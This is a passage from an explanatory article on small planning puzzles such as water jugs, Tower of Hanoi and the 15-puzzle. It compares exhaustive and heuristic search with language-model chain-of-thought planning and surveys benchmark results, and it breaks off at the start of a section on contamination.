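# How reliably language models solve small planning puzzles by chain of thought, compared with exhaustive search

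## Planning puzzles and the two ways of solving them

In the best-known version of the water-jug problem, the solver has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and must measure out exactly 4 litres. The jugs have no markings, so the solver can only fill a jug to the brim, empty it, or pour from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. This is an example of a planning puzzle, in which nothing is hidden or left to chance and a solution is a sequence of moves that leads from the starting situation to the desired one.

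A search program of a few lines solves the jug puzzle in milliseconds by working through the possibilities. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead writes out some reasoning and then a list of moves, which may or may not solve the puzzle. Since 2022 researchers have used puzzles like this one to study how well language models plan, and they still disagree.

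### States, actions and plans

The vocabulary for such puzzles is much older than language models. Anderson (1993) traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, and calls the state "probably the most basic term" in their account.

A *state* is a complete description of the puzzle at one moment. In the jug puzzle, the state (x, y) means x litres in the 3-litre jug and y litres in the 5-litre jug, so the puzzle starts at (0, 0). An *action* is a legal move that turns one state into another. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the puzzle with six actions: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either jug into the other. Pouring the small jug into the large one moves δ = min(x, 5 − y) litres, the lesser of the water in the small jug and the room left in the large one. The state (x, y) then becomes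 (x − δ, y + δ).

The *goal* is a condition that some states meet and others do not. Here it is 4 litres in one jug, and since only the larger jug can hold that much, every state with y = 4 is a goal state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions from the starting state to a goal state. One plan for the jugs has six actions and passes through these states:

(0, 0) → (0, 5) → (3, 2) → (0, 2) → (2, 0) → (2, 5) → (3, 4)

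The plan is to fill the large jug, fill the small one from it, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, fill the large jug again, and top up the small jug from it. The small jug has room for only 1 more litre, which leaves 4 litres in the large one.

A puzzle's *state space* consists of all its states and the actions that connect them. With whole litres there are (3 + 1) × (5 + 1) = 24 conceivable states. Some of these, such as (1, 2), can't be reached, because every action leaves at least one jug full or empty. An *instance* is one puzzle with its numbers, starting state and goal fixed. Jugs of 4 and 9 litres with a target of 6 would be another instance of the same problem.

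Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, define such a puzzle as ⟨S, A, s₀, S_G, f⟩, where S is a finite set of states, A is a set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, S_G is the set of goal states, and f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. For the jugs, f((0, 5), pour large into small) = (3, 2). A plan is correct if each action leads, under f, to the next state in the sequence and the last state is in S_G.

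The missionaries and cannibals problem has the same structure. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. A state can be written as three numbers: the missionaries on the starting bank, the cannibals there, and 1 if the boat is there or 0 if it isn't. The puzzle starts at (3, 3, 1). The Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves disks between pegs, and Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, also have this structure.

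Researchers usually write larger puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. In the Blocksworld example in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), putting down a block has the precondition that the hand is holding it and the effects that the block is on the table and the hand is empty. A *planner* is a general search program that accepts any puzzle in this language.

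### Exhaustive search

Exhaustive search is a simple procedure. The program starts with a list containing only the starting state, and it records every state it visits. It takes a state from the list, applies every legal action, and adds to the list each resulting state that is not yet on record. It repeats this until it reaches a goal state or the list is empty. If the list empties first, the program has examined every reachable state without finding the goal, so no plan exists.

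If the program examines states in the order it found them, the method is *breadth-first search*. It reaches all states one action from the start before any that are two actions away, and so on, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. The record of visited states keeps it from filling and emptying the same jug forever. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) reproduces a 1983 formulation of the jug problem that avoided loops with two rules: do not undo the previous action, and do not return to a state already on the path.

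The search can begin only after a person has turned the story about jugs and a tap into states, written as pairs of numbers, and actions, written as six functions. Wray and colleagues quote Newell's 1969 suspicion that changes of representation like this one "might constitute a substantial part of problem solving". A language model can start from the story itself, so a fair comparison has to keep track of who did this step.

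### Planning by chain of thought

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is therefore a product:

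P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.9 after the words "the small jug now holds". About one run in ten will continue with a different token, and every later token depends on that choice. This random choice of tokens, called *sampling*, is why two runs on the same puzzle may end in different plans. The software can also take the most probable token every time, a setting known as greedy decoding. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the most probable token may still be wrong. The loop that generates tokens doesn't track the jugs' contents or enforce their capacities. The puzzle's rules affect the answer only to the extent that the prompt and the model's training make continuations that follow them more probable.

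A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such chains by prompting alone. They put worked examples, usually eight, before the question, each with a question, steps and an answer, and sufficiently large models then wrote their own steps. To test what the steps contributed, they also had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as using no chain, which suggests that the steps help because of their content and because they come before the answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes later work showing that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain without examples.

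*Reasoning models* write a long chain of thought without any such prompt, because their developers trained them to. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, give as examples OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Claude and Gemini. One common training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that ended in correct answers.

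*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes transcripts of a model solving a jug puzzle, which asks for 3 litres, before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model tried several routes, found the best one, with ten operations, and then rechecked it until its output ended without an answer. After training on jug puzzles, it found the same route, checked the ten states once and answered correctly. After further training on other tasks, it still answered correctly, and its chain of thought shrank from 1,631 characters to 780. The model had therefore found a plan before training but failed to stop and report it. This is only one puzzle, but it shows that a missing answer does not always mean the model failed to find a plan.

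Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) write in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that, unlike planners, language models "perform no explicit combinatorial search". This is right about the mechanism, since the sampling loop keeps no list of unexplored states. However, a chain of thought can still contain a search written out in words, with attempts, dead ends and returns to an earlier state. Such a search is not guaranteed to cover every branch or keep track of the states already visited.

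### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists judge a planning method by whether it is *sound*, meaning every plan it returns is correct, and *complete*, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists.

Breadth-first search is sound and complete, provided that the encoding of the puzzle is too. Cao and colleagues say this depends on two small functions, one that lists the states reachable in one action and one that recognises a goal state. In the jug puzzle, the first function would be unsound if it allowed someone to fill a jug partway. The search would then return a one-action plan, "put 4 litres in the large jug", which no one can carry out with unmarked jugs. If the programmer forgot the two emptying actions, the function would be incomplete, and the search would reach only eight states, none of them with 4 litres, and wrongly report that the puzzle has no solution.

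Time and memory also limit exhaustive search. Debnath and colleagues ran breadth-first search within a fixed budget on 200 Blocksworld instances and solved 126. They did not count the other 74 as unsolvable, because a search that stops early does not show whether a plan exists.

A language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. To fix the unsoundness, they use a *validator*, a program that executes a plan step by step and accepts it only if every action is legal and the goal is reached. They discard any plan that fails, so the model and the validator together are sound. No such fix exists for incompleteness, because when a model returns no valid plan, the puzzle may be unsolvable, or the model may have missed a plan that it would find on the next run. *Thought of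 Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) criticized the planning methods then being built on language models for giving up both properties and for being inefficient. It proposed that the model write the search code instead.

### Why give a model a puzzle that code can solve

Small planning puzzles, such as measuring out 4 litres of water, are useful tests because a program can decide exactly whether a plan works, without human graders or a model answer to compare it with. The experimenter can also set the difficulty without changing the rules. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and ten disks need 1,023. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, add that a program can generate new instances from a formal specification, which makes it less likely that a model has met the answer in its training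 data. If the developer lets outsiders read the chain of thought, a simulator can also replay its steps and find the first illegal one. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude and DeepSeek models for most of their experiments because OpenAI's o-series did not allow this access. A readable chain is still only partial evidence about the computation behind it. Wei and colleagues wrote that it suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and left a full account of that computation as an open question.

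### A short history of the dispute

Researchers have used puzzles as test problems since the early decades of artificial intelligence, when Newell and Simon built general problem-solving programs. In 1968 Saul Amarel reformulated missionaries and cannibals five times, making it easier to solve each time. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that chain-of-thought prompting improved large models' answers to arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions, which raised the possibility that it would also help with planning. Studies from 2022 to 2024, including *PlanBench* and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), found that models could not plan reliably. The latter concluded that they "can't plan in autonomous mode". In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues reported that even reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*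 (2025) replied that the test had counted output limits and unsolvable instances as failures of reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues, in a study first posted in November 2025 and since extended to a 2026 model, found that the best frontier models rival leading planners.

Researchers still disagree after that last result. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues described models as brittle on planning benchmarks, and in October Debnath and colleagues called them unreliable. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups are judging different models. Huang and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and Debnath and colleagues base their opening verdict on earlier studies, whereas Corrêa and colleagues tested some of the strongest commercial systems available. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. They write that classical planners still have a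 decisive advantage in finding a shortest plan, which breadth-first search does by design.

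## Solving the puzzle exhaustively first

A comparison between a language model and a search program should begin with the search, because the experimenter needs its results to interpret the model's answers. An exhaustive search establishes whether a plan exists, which determines whether a model's answer of "no plan exists" is correct. It also finds the length of the shortest plan, so the experimenter can tell whether a model's eight-action plan is optimal or whether six actions would have been enough. The search also counts the reachable states, which shows how much work an exhaustive method must do on that instance.

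### The program

Let a be the capacity of the small jug and b the capacity of the large one. The six actions are then:

- fill the small jug: (x, y) → (a, y)
- fill the large jug: (x, y) → (x, b)
- empty the small jug: (x, y) → (0, y)
- empty the large jug: (x, y) → (x, 0)
- pour small into large: (x, y) → (x − δ, y + δ), with δ = min(x, b − y)
- pour large into small: (x, y) → (x + δ, y − δ), with δ = min(y, a − x)

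*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* gives an example of a pour that ignores the minimum in the pouring formula. With jugs of 3 and 5 litres, a solver in state (3, 2) pours the small jug into the large one and writes down (1, 5). The small jug has lost 2 litres, but the large one has gained 3. The small jug held 3 litres and the large one had room for 3, so the formula gives δ = min(3, 3) = 3 and the correct result is (0, 5).

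Breadth-first search needs only these six functions, a starting state and a test for the goal. The version below is close to the one that Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, teaches at the University of Basel:

```
if start is a goal: return the empty plan
queue = [start]
seen  = {start}
while queue is not empty:
    s = take the first state from queue
    for each action:
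        t = the state that the action produces from s
        if t is not in seen:
            note that t came from s by this action
            if t is a goal: return the actions that led to t
            add t to seen and to the end of queue
return "unsolvable"
```

The queue holds states whose successors the program has not yet computed, and `seen` records every state it has reached. When the program reaches a goal state, it traces the recorded steps back to the start to recover the plan. An action that changes nothing, such as filling a full jug, produces a state already in `seen`, so the program discards it.

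The opening line, which tests the starting state, is easy to forget. The loop tests only the new states it produces, so it never tests the start. Without the opening line, if the start already meets the goal, the program looks for a longer plan or wrongly reports that there is none. Helmert shows his students a version without that line and asks them to find the bug.

### The 3-and-5-litre puzzle, layer by layer

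For the jugs of 3 and 5 litres, the program finds the following new states at each distance from the start. The table continues past the goal until no new states remain.

| Actions from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 0), (0, 5) |
| 2 | (3, 5), (0, 3), (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3), (0, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 5), (2, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 0), (2, 5) |
| 6 | (0, 1), **(3, 4)** |
| 7 | (3, 1), (0, 4) |

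From (0, 0), only the two filling actions change the state. From (3, 0), the program can fill the large jug, which gives (3, 5), or pour the 3 litres into it, which gives (0, 3). From (0, 5), it can fill the small jug, which gives (3, 5) again and is discarded as a repeat, or pour from the large jug into the small one, which gives (3, 2). The state (3, 5) is a dead end because emptying either jug leads back to a state the program has already recorded.

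After that, each layer has two states, one on each of two routes. The route that opens with the large jug is the six-action plan from the previous section, through (0, 5), (3, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 5) to (3, 4). The search adds the information that nothing shorter exists. This is also the only plan with six actions, because each state on it has just one predecessor in the layer before. The route that opens with the small jug takes eight:

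(0, 0) → (3, 0) → (0, 3) → (3, 3) → (1, 5) → (1, 0) → (0, 1) → (3, 1) → (0, 4)

The table lists (0, 4) at seven actions rather than eight because emptying the small jug at (3, 4) gets there sooner. The layers contain 16 of the 24 conceivable states. The other eight are the ones where both jugs are partly full. If the program tries the actions in the order listed above, it has reached 14 of the 16 states by the time it finds the goal.

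Hand-written solutions to such puzzles can be wrong even when they look right. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits* gives an example solution for these same jugs that stops at (2, 5), one pour short of the goal, and wrongly describes that state as having 4 litres in the large jug.

### Which targets two jugs can measure

For two jugs and a tap, arithmetic shows whether a plan exists, without search. If jugs of a and b litres start empty, a target of g litres is possible exactly when g is at most the larger jug's capacity and is divisible by the greatest common divisor of the two capacities, gcd(a, b). Devadas and Lehman (2005) prove the divisibility condition in both directions in *Number Theory I*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

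Other targets are impossible because the actions can only produce amounts that are multiples of gcd(a, b). Both jugs start empty, and filling or emptying a jug leaves it with its full capacity or nothing. After a pour, one jug is empty or full, and the other holds the combined water minus 0, a or b. So every amount has the form s·a + t·b for some integers s and t. Since gcd(a, b) divides both a and b, it divides every such amount. With jugs of 3 and 6 gallons, every amount is a multiple of 3, so no sequence of moves can produce 4 gallons.

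The proof in the other direction gives a procedure for measuring g litres. If gcd(a, b) divides g, then integers s and t exist with g = s·a + t·b. Adding b to s and subtracting a from t leaves the sum unchanged, so one can always choose a positive s. The solver fills the small jug s times, pours it into the large jug each time, and empties the large jug whenever it becomes full. This draws s·a litres from the tap, throws away some multiple of b, and leaves between 0 and b litres, which can only be g. The solver doesn't need to know s, because it can repeat these steps until g appears. Meyer (2014) mentions the size condition in *Number Theory*, saying that any amount divisible by gcd(a, b) can go into a bucket "if there's room for it".

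For the 3- and 5-litre jugs, 4 = 3 × 3 − 1 × 5, so the recipe gives the eight-action plan, which fills the small jug three times and empties the large one once. The recipe finds a plan, but it can be much longer than the shortest one. Devadas and Lehman use it to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 21 and 26 gallons. It first produces 3 gallons after 52 actions, in the small jug. Breadth-first search finds a 38-action plan that starts by filling the larger jug.

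The arithmetic is quicker where the answer is no. For jugs of 899 and 1,147 gallons and a target of 2, Euclid's algorithm replaces the larger number by its remainder on division by the smaller until the remainder is 0:

gcd(1147, 899) = gcd(899, 248) = gcd(248, 155) = gcd(155, 93) = gcd(93, 62) = gcd(62, 31) = 31

No plan exists because 31 does not divide 2. An exhaustive search would also show this after listing the 132 reachable states, out of more than a million conceivable ones.

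*The Water Jugs Problem* (Thomas, 1995) compares search with mathematics on a puzzle with jugs of 7 and 3 litres and a target of 5. Thomas describes search as a way to solve the puzzle for one set of numbers, and mathematics as a way to find which numbers allow a solution. He points out that a single action could replace the first three in his printed search plan. Even with that change, the plan is not the shortest, because filling the 7-litre jug first reaches his goal state in nine actions. The article mentions both depth-first and breadth-first search, but only breadth-first search guarantees a shortest plan.

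### Proving that no plan exists

The two-jug test is unreliable when its assumptions don't hold, such as when a jug starts partly full. Suppose a 12-litre jug holds 9 litres and an 8-litre jug is empty. The greatest common divisor of the capacities is 4, so the test would rule out 5 litres. But the solver can fill the 8-litre jug and top up the larger one from it, which takes 3 litres and leaves 5.

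The test can also err in the other direction. Take a full 8-unit jug and two empty 5-unit jugs, with no tap and no drain, so that the only action is to pour from one jug into another. The goal is to have 4 units in any jug. The greatest common divisor of 8, 5 and 5 is 1, which divides 4, and a careless solver might conclude that some plan must exist. Breadth-first search from (8, 0, 0) finds these states:

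| Pours from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 5, 0), (3, 0, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 5, 3), (0, 3, 5) |
| 3 | (5, 0, 3), (5, 3, 0) |

Every pour from the last two states leads back to a state already in the table, so the queue is empty and the program returns "unsolvable". The seven states prove this because no jug in any of them holds 4 units and no pour leads to a state outside the table. A reader can check this by hand by trying every pour from each state.

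*A Graph-Theoretic Model for a Generic Three-Jug Puzzle* (2023) represents the puzzle as a graph, with states as points and pours as arrows between them. The puzzle has a solution exactly when a path of arrows leads from the start to the goal. Changing one jug can create such a path. In the classic puzzle, with jugs of 8, 5 and 3 units, seven pours divide the 8 units into two lots of 4.

A failed attempt by a person or a model, however long, is much weaker evidence. It shows only that the sequences tried don't work, and there are infinitely many sequences because one can pour back and forth forever. The search avoids this problem by listing states, of which there are only seven.

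### Why the search stops, and why its first plan is shortest

The program adds a state to the queue only if it is not yet in `seen`, and adds it to `seen` at the same time, so no state can enter the queue twice. Each pass through the loop removes one state from the queue. With 16 reachable states, the loop runs at most 16 times and tries at most 16 × 6 = 96 actions. Without `seen`, the program would have to consider sequences of actions instead of states, and there are 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of six actions alone.

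The program finds a shortest plan because it reaches states in order of their distance from the start. Suppose it has queued all states at distance k, which form layer k, ahead of anything farther away. Each state at distance k + 1 is one action from some state in layer k, so the program finds it when it processes that layer. It can't have found that state earlier, because one action from a closer state leads no farther than distance k. All states at distance k + 1 therefore join the queue behind layer k and ahead of layer k + 2. This ordering holds for the start, so it holds for every layer, and the first goal state the program meets is one of the nearest.

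"Shortest" here means fewest actions. As Helmert notes, breadth-first search is optimal only if all actions cost the same. In the 3-and-5-litre puzzle, the six-action plan fills the large jug twice and draws 10 litres from the tap, while the eight-action plan fills the small jug three times and draws 9. If the aim were to use the least water, the longer plan would be better, and finding it would require a search that processes states in order of total water drawn.

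Textbooks differ slightly on what completeness includes. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a method semi-complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and complete if it also stops when none does. Breadth-first search is complete on a finite state space if it records visited states. Without the record it is only semi-complete, and on the 8-5-5 puzzle, which has no solution, it would revisit the same states forever.

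Exhaustive search always finds a solution if one exists and three conditions hold. One condition is that the state space is finite, which depends partly on how the programmer describes the states. If each state also included the total amount of water drawn so far, the jug puzzle would have infinitely many states. The program would still find a way to measure 4 litres with jugs of 3 and 5 litres, but with jugs of 3 and 6 litres it would never finish.

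The encoding must also be correct. As the previous section showed, leaving out the emptying actions makes the jug puzzle look impossible, and deliberate shortcuts carry the same risk. Thomas describes a method from a 1965 puzzle book that allows at most two options at each point, which makes the search much smaller. He warns that the method comes with no guarantee of finding a solution, and that showing it always works takes a substantial proof. The six-action version needs no such proof because it includes every possible action.

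The remaining condition is enough time and memory, which small jug puzzles meet trivially and slightly larger puzzles may not.

### How quickly state spaces grow

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame, and a move slides a tile into the empty square. The tiles and the empty square have 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and half of them, 181,440, are reachable from any given start. At 100,000 generated states per second, the speed Helmert assumes in his examples, a program could cover all the reachable arrangements in about five seconds.

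The 15-puzzle is the same game on a 4 × 4 frame, with 16!/2 reachable states, about 10¹³. In *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, Korf and Schultze (2005) ran the first complete breadth-first search of it. The search took 28 days and 8 hours and used up to 1.4 terabytes of disk space. They found that the hardest positions need 80 moves and that there are exactly 17 of them.

A search of this size depends on recognising repeated states. Without a record of them, exploring every path to the average solution depth of 53 moves would generate 2.5 × 10¹⁷ nodes, some 25,000 times the number of distinct states. Even with a correct program, disk errors ruined several attempts at the month-long run. Such errors are too rare for most users to notice, but they occurred almost weekly at this scale until the researchers protected the run by storing the data redundantly. They then checked the number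 of states found against 16!/2, and the two matched exactly.

Rubik's Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 reachable states, about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. Helmert estimates the cost of breadth-first search on it with 13 successors per state and 32 bytes per node. Searching to depth 8 takes 147 minutes and 26 gibibytes of memory, and depth 10 takes 17 days. Depth 18, a typical solution length, takes 38 million years. (These figures include repeated states, and the last exceeds the number of positions the cube has.)

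In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) covered every position of the Rubik's Cube and proved that none needs more than 20 moves. They split the positions into about 2.2 billion sets rather than using plain breadth-first search, then used symmetry and a further reduction to cut these to about 56 million. The computation took roughly 35 years of processor time on computers at Google. Because one position was already known to need 20 moves, they only had to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each of the others, not a shortest one. On random positions, a desktop computer found such solutions about ten thousand times as fast as it found shortest ones.

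| Puzzle | Reachable states | Actions to the farthest state |
|---|---|---|
| Jugs of 8, 5 and 5, no tap | 7 | 3 |
| Jugs of 3 and 5 with a tap | 16 | 7 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 59,049 | 1,023 |
| 8-puzzle | 181,440 | 31 |
| 15-puzzle | about 10¹³ | 80 |
| Rubik's Cube | about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 |

The number of states and the length of the plan are separate measures of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk is on one of three pegs and the rules fix the order on each peg, so n disks have 3ⁿ states. Ten disks have only 59,049 states, but the shortest plan for moving them all to another peg takes over a thousand moves. Rubik's Cube has vastly more states, but it can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The ten-disk puzzle is therefore much easier to search exhaustively, even though its plan takes far longer to write out.

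### Heuristic search and planners

Breadth-first search doesn't use the goal to select which state to examine next, so in the 15-puzzle it explores moves that scramble the tiles as readily as moves that put them in place. *Heuristic search* selects the next state using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

The best-known method of this kind is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which dates from 1968. For each state n it calculates

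f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of actions taken to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. It always takes the state with the lowest f from the queue. For sliding tiles, a common h adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. A tile two columns and one row away contributes 3. Since a move shifts one tile by one square, the true number of remaining moves can't be smaller than this sum.

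If h never overestimates, and the program updates its record whenever it finds a shorter route to a state, A* still guarantees a shortest plan. When it takes a goal state from the queue, that state has the lowest f in the queue. Any other plan must pass through a state still in the queue, and that state's f is a lower limit on the length of every plan through it, so no other plan can be shorter. Breadth-first search can stop as soon as it generates a goal state, but A* must wait until it takes one from the queue, because the guarantee depends on that state having the lowest f. With h = 0 for every state, A* goes through the layers in the same order as breadth-first search. A better estimate lets it skip more states, but it still has to store those it generates, and it often runs out of memory before it runs out of time.

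An estimate based on rows and columns doesn't work for jug or block puzzles, but a general planner derives its own estimates from the puzzle's description in PDDL. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) introduced a widely used example, Fast Downward, which searches forward from the starting state, guided by heuristics. Users can set such a planner to look for a shortest plan or to accept any plan, which is usually much faster.

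Large instances need a time limit even with heuristics or planners. A plan found before the deadline is still correct, and it is a shortest plan if it came from breadth-first search or from A* under the conditions above. But the search may stop before finding a plan that exists, so an empty result no longer proves that there is none. An interrupted breadth-first search can still give a lower bound on plan length. If it has checked every state within k actions of the start without reaching a goal, any plan must have at least k + 1 actions. Stopping the jug search after five layers, for example, would prove that measuring 4 litres takes at least six actions, but not that six are enough.

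Fast Downward reports these outcomes separately. *Exit Codes*, in its documentation, lists one code for a task that is "provably unsolvable", another for a search that ended without a solution, and others for running out of memory or time. In a discussion on the Fast Downward (2012) issue tracker, a developer explained the second result as "Algorithm reported no solution, but is not complete". According to the documentation, only one kind of search, hill climbing, currently uses the code for proven unsolvability, so a user who receives the second code has to know which search ran before drawing any conclusion from it. An experimenter using the search as an answer key should label an instance unsolvable only if a complete search finished, and should mark instances that hit a limit as undecided.

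## Choosing the instances

There are 1,120 two-jug instances with whole-litre jugs of different sizes up to 15 litres and a target no larger than the bigger jug. Breadth-first search checks them all within seconds and finds that 880 have a plan and 240 have none. The experimenter still has to choose which ones to give the model. If the instances are too easy, every model gets the same score. If they are well known, a model may repeat an answer from its training data. If they all have a plan, the test can't show whether the model recognises an impossible goal.

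### Measures of difficulty

Researchers grade the difficulty of planning puzzles by the length of the shortest plan, the number of reachable states, the number of moves available from a state (branching), or the number of nodes a solver examines before it finds a plan. These measures often rank the same puzzles differently.

| Instance | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Most moves from one state | States recorded by breadth-first search |
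|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugs of 99 and 100, target 1 | 2 | 398 | 4 | at most 6 |
| Jugs of 3 and 5, target 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 11 | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| Jugs of 5 and 14, target 2 | 14 | 38 | 4 | at most 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 127 | 2,187 | 3 | over 2,000 |

These puzzles differ little in branching, the number of moves that change the current state. They differ more in the number of reachable states, but that number can be a poor guide to difficulty. Two jugs of a and b litres that start empty have 2(a + b)/gcd(a, b) reachable states, so large jugs whose capacities have no common divisor above 1 have many. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* lists large capacities and the lack of a common divisor among the things that make jug puzzles harder. But with jugs of 99 and 100 litres, a solver can measure 1 litre in two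 moves, by filling the larger jug and pouring it into the smaller one.

Plan length can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. The seven-disk Tower of Hanoi has by far the longest plan in the table, but a solver can write it out without searching. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. Applying the same rule to the smaller stacks produces all 127 moves. A model that has learned this rule has to apply it accurately many times but needs very little planning. Missionaries and cannibals has a much shorter plan, but halfway through, the solver has to take two people back to the starting bank, which looks like a step away from the goal.

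Shojaee and colleagues observed this mismatch in a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Their result doesn't show whether the model did better on the Tower of Hanoi because of its simple rule or because that puzzle appeared more often in its training data.

Two-jug puzzles can also be solved by a simple rule, the fill-and-pour recipe from the previous section. The recipe gives two routes to the target, one starting with the small jug and the other with the large jug, and the shorter route is the shortest plan. A long two-jug plan therefore tests arithmetic and record-keeping more than the choice of moves.

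### Jug puzzles graded by plan length

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 100 water-jug instances graded by the length of the shortest solution. They built the set to test whether language models can write rules for SOAR, a problem-solving program modelled on human cognition. They count the starting state as a step, so their solution lengths are one higher than the number of actions. The 25 easy instances take 4 actions, the 25 medium ones take 6 or 8, and the 30 hard ones are listed at 10 to 16. The other 20 have three jugs and take 2 to 6 actions.

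Four of the instances use jugs of 5 and 14 litres. Measuring 4 litres takes 4 actions, 1 litre takes 6, 3 litres takes 12 and 2 litres takes 14. All four have the same 38 reachable states, so an experimenter can vary the plan length while keeping the jugs and the reachable states fixed.

The set also shows how much difficulty depends on the solver. As a baseline, Yuan and colleagues ran simple hand-written rules in SOAR. On the instances they solved, the rules took an average of 86 steps in the easy group, about 7,700 in the medium group and about 148,000 in the hard group. They failed to solve more than half of the hard instances within the limit of 500,000 steps. Breadth-first search would visit at most 44 states on any hard instance, because no more are reachable. The rules must therefore have returned to the same states thousands of times.

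One of the two-jug labels is wrong. The set lists 10 actions as the minimum for jugs of 3 and 14 litres with a target of 2, and places this instance in the hard group. However, a solver can reach the target in 8 actions by filling the large jug, then pouring 3 litres into the small jug four times and emptying the small jug between pours. This leaves 11, 8, 5 and then 2 litres in the large jug. The other 79 two-jug labels are correct, but the error is a good reason to rerun the search on any set taken from elsewhere.

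### Rail puzzles graded by search effort

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Planning*, graded their puzzles by solver nodes instead. Their benchmark, Railbound-Bench, follows the rules of a video game about railways. The model sees a picture of a grid with some rails, several numbered cars and an engine. It adds a limited number of track pieces and submits the complete layout. A simulator moves all the cars at once, one cell per step. The layout works only if the cars reach the engine in the right order without colliding or leaving the rails. After a failure, the model sees pictures of what went wrong and may try again, submitting up to five layouts in total. It cannot use code or other tools.

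The solver tries the possible track pieces whenever a car is about to enter an empty cell, and it counts each choice as one node. The main set has 200 puzzles that each need more than 100,000 nodes. An extended set of 1,000 puzzles has 598 that need at most 1,000 nodes, 300 that need 1,001 to 100,000, and 102 that need more.

In runs from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the nine models tested, solving 30.5% of the main set at the first attempt and 59.5% within five. GPT-6 Astra solved 39.5% within five, and none of the other seven got above 10%. The only Anthropic model tested was Claude Haiku 5.5, from the company's smallest and cheapest line. On the extended set, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 98.2% of the easy puzzles and 55.9% of the hard ones within five attempts, so search effort predicts where it fails.

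Search effort leaves out how much track the cars share, which is also an important predictor of failure. Li and colleagues counted the rail cells that two or more cars share in the reference solution. Among puzzles of medium search effort, the success rate of a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, fell from 76% when the cars shared at most two cells to 4% when they shared more than twelve. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it fell from 100% to 80%. In a statistical model of all 1,000 puzzles, shared cells and opposing traffic predicted GPT-6.1 Terra's failures about as strongly as search effort did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, search effort was the strongest predictor, but opposing traffic still added predictive power.

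On a sample of 180 puzzles, replacing the picture with an exact text description raised GPT-6.1 Terra's first-attempt score only from 22.8% to 24.3%, so the pictures were not the main obstacle. The model was much better at predicting what a given plan would do than at constructing one. When the researchers gave it a finished layout as text and asked where the cars would be after 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, it got all four answers right in 91.3% of cases.

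For a jug test, shortest plan length is still the most practical measure, because breadth-first search already produces it and readers understand it. The experimenter should also publish the number of reachable states and the number of jugs, but should treat all three as descriptions of the puzzle, because only the models' results show which instances are hard for models.

### Recalling the answer to a famous puzzle

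*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The 3-and-5-litre puzzle is so well known that a correct plan for it shows very little about a model's ability to plan.

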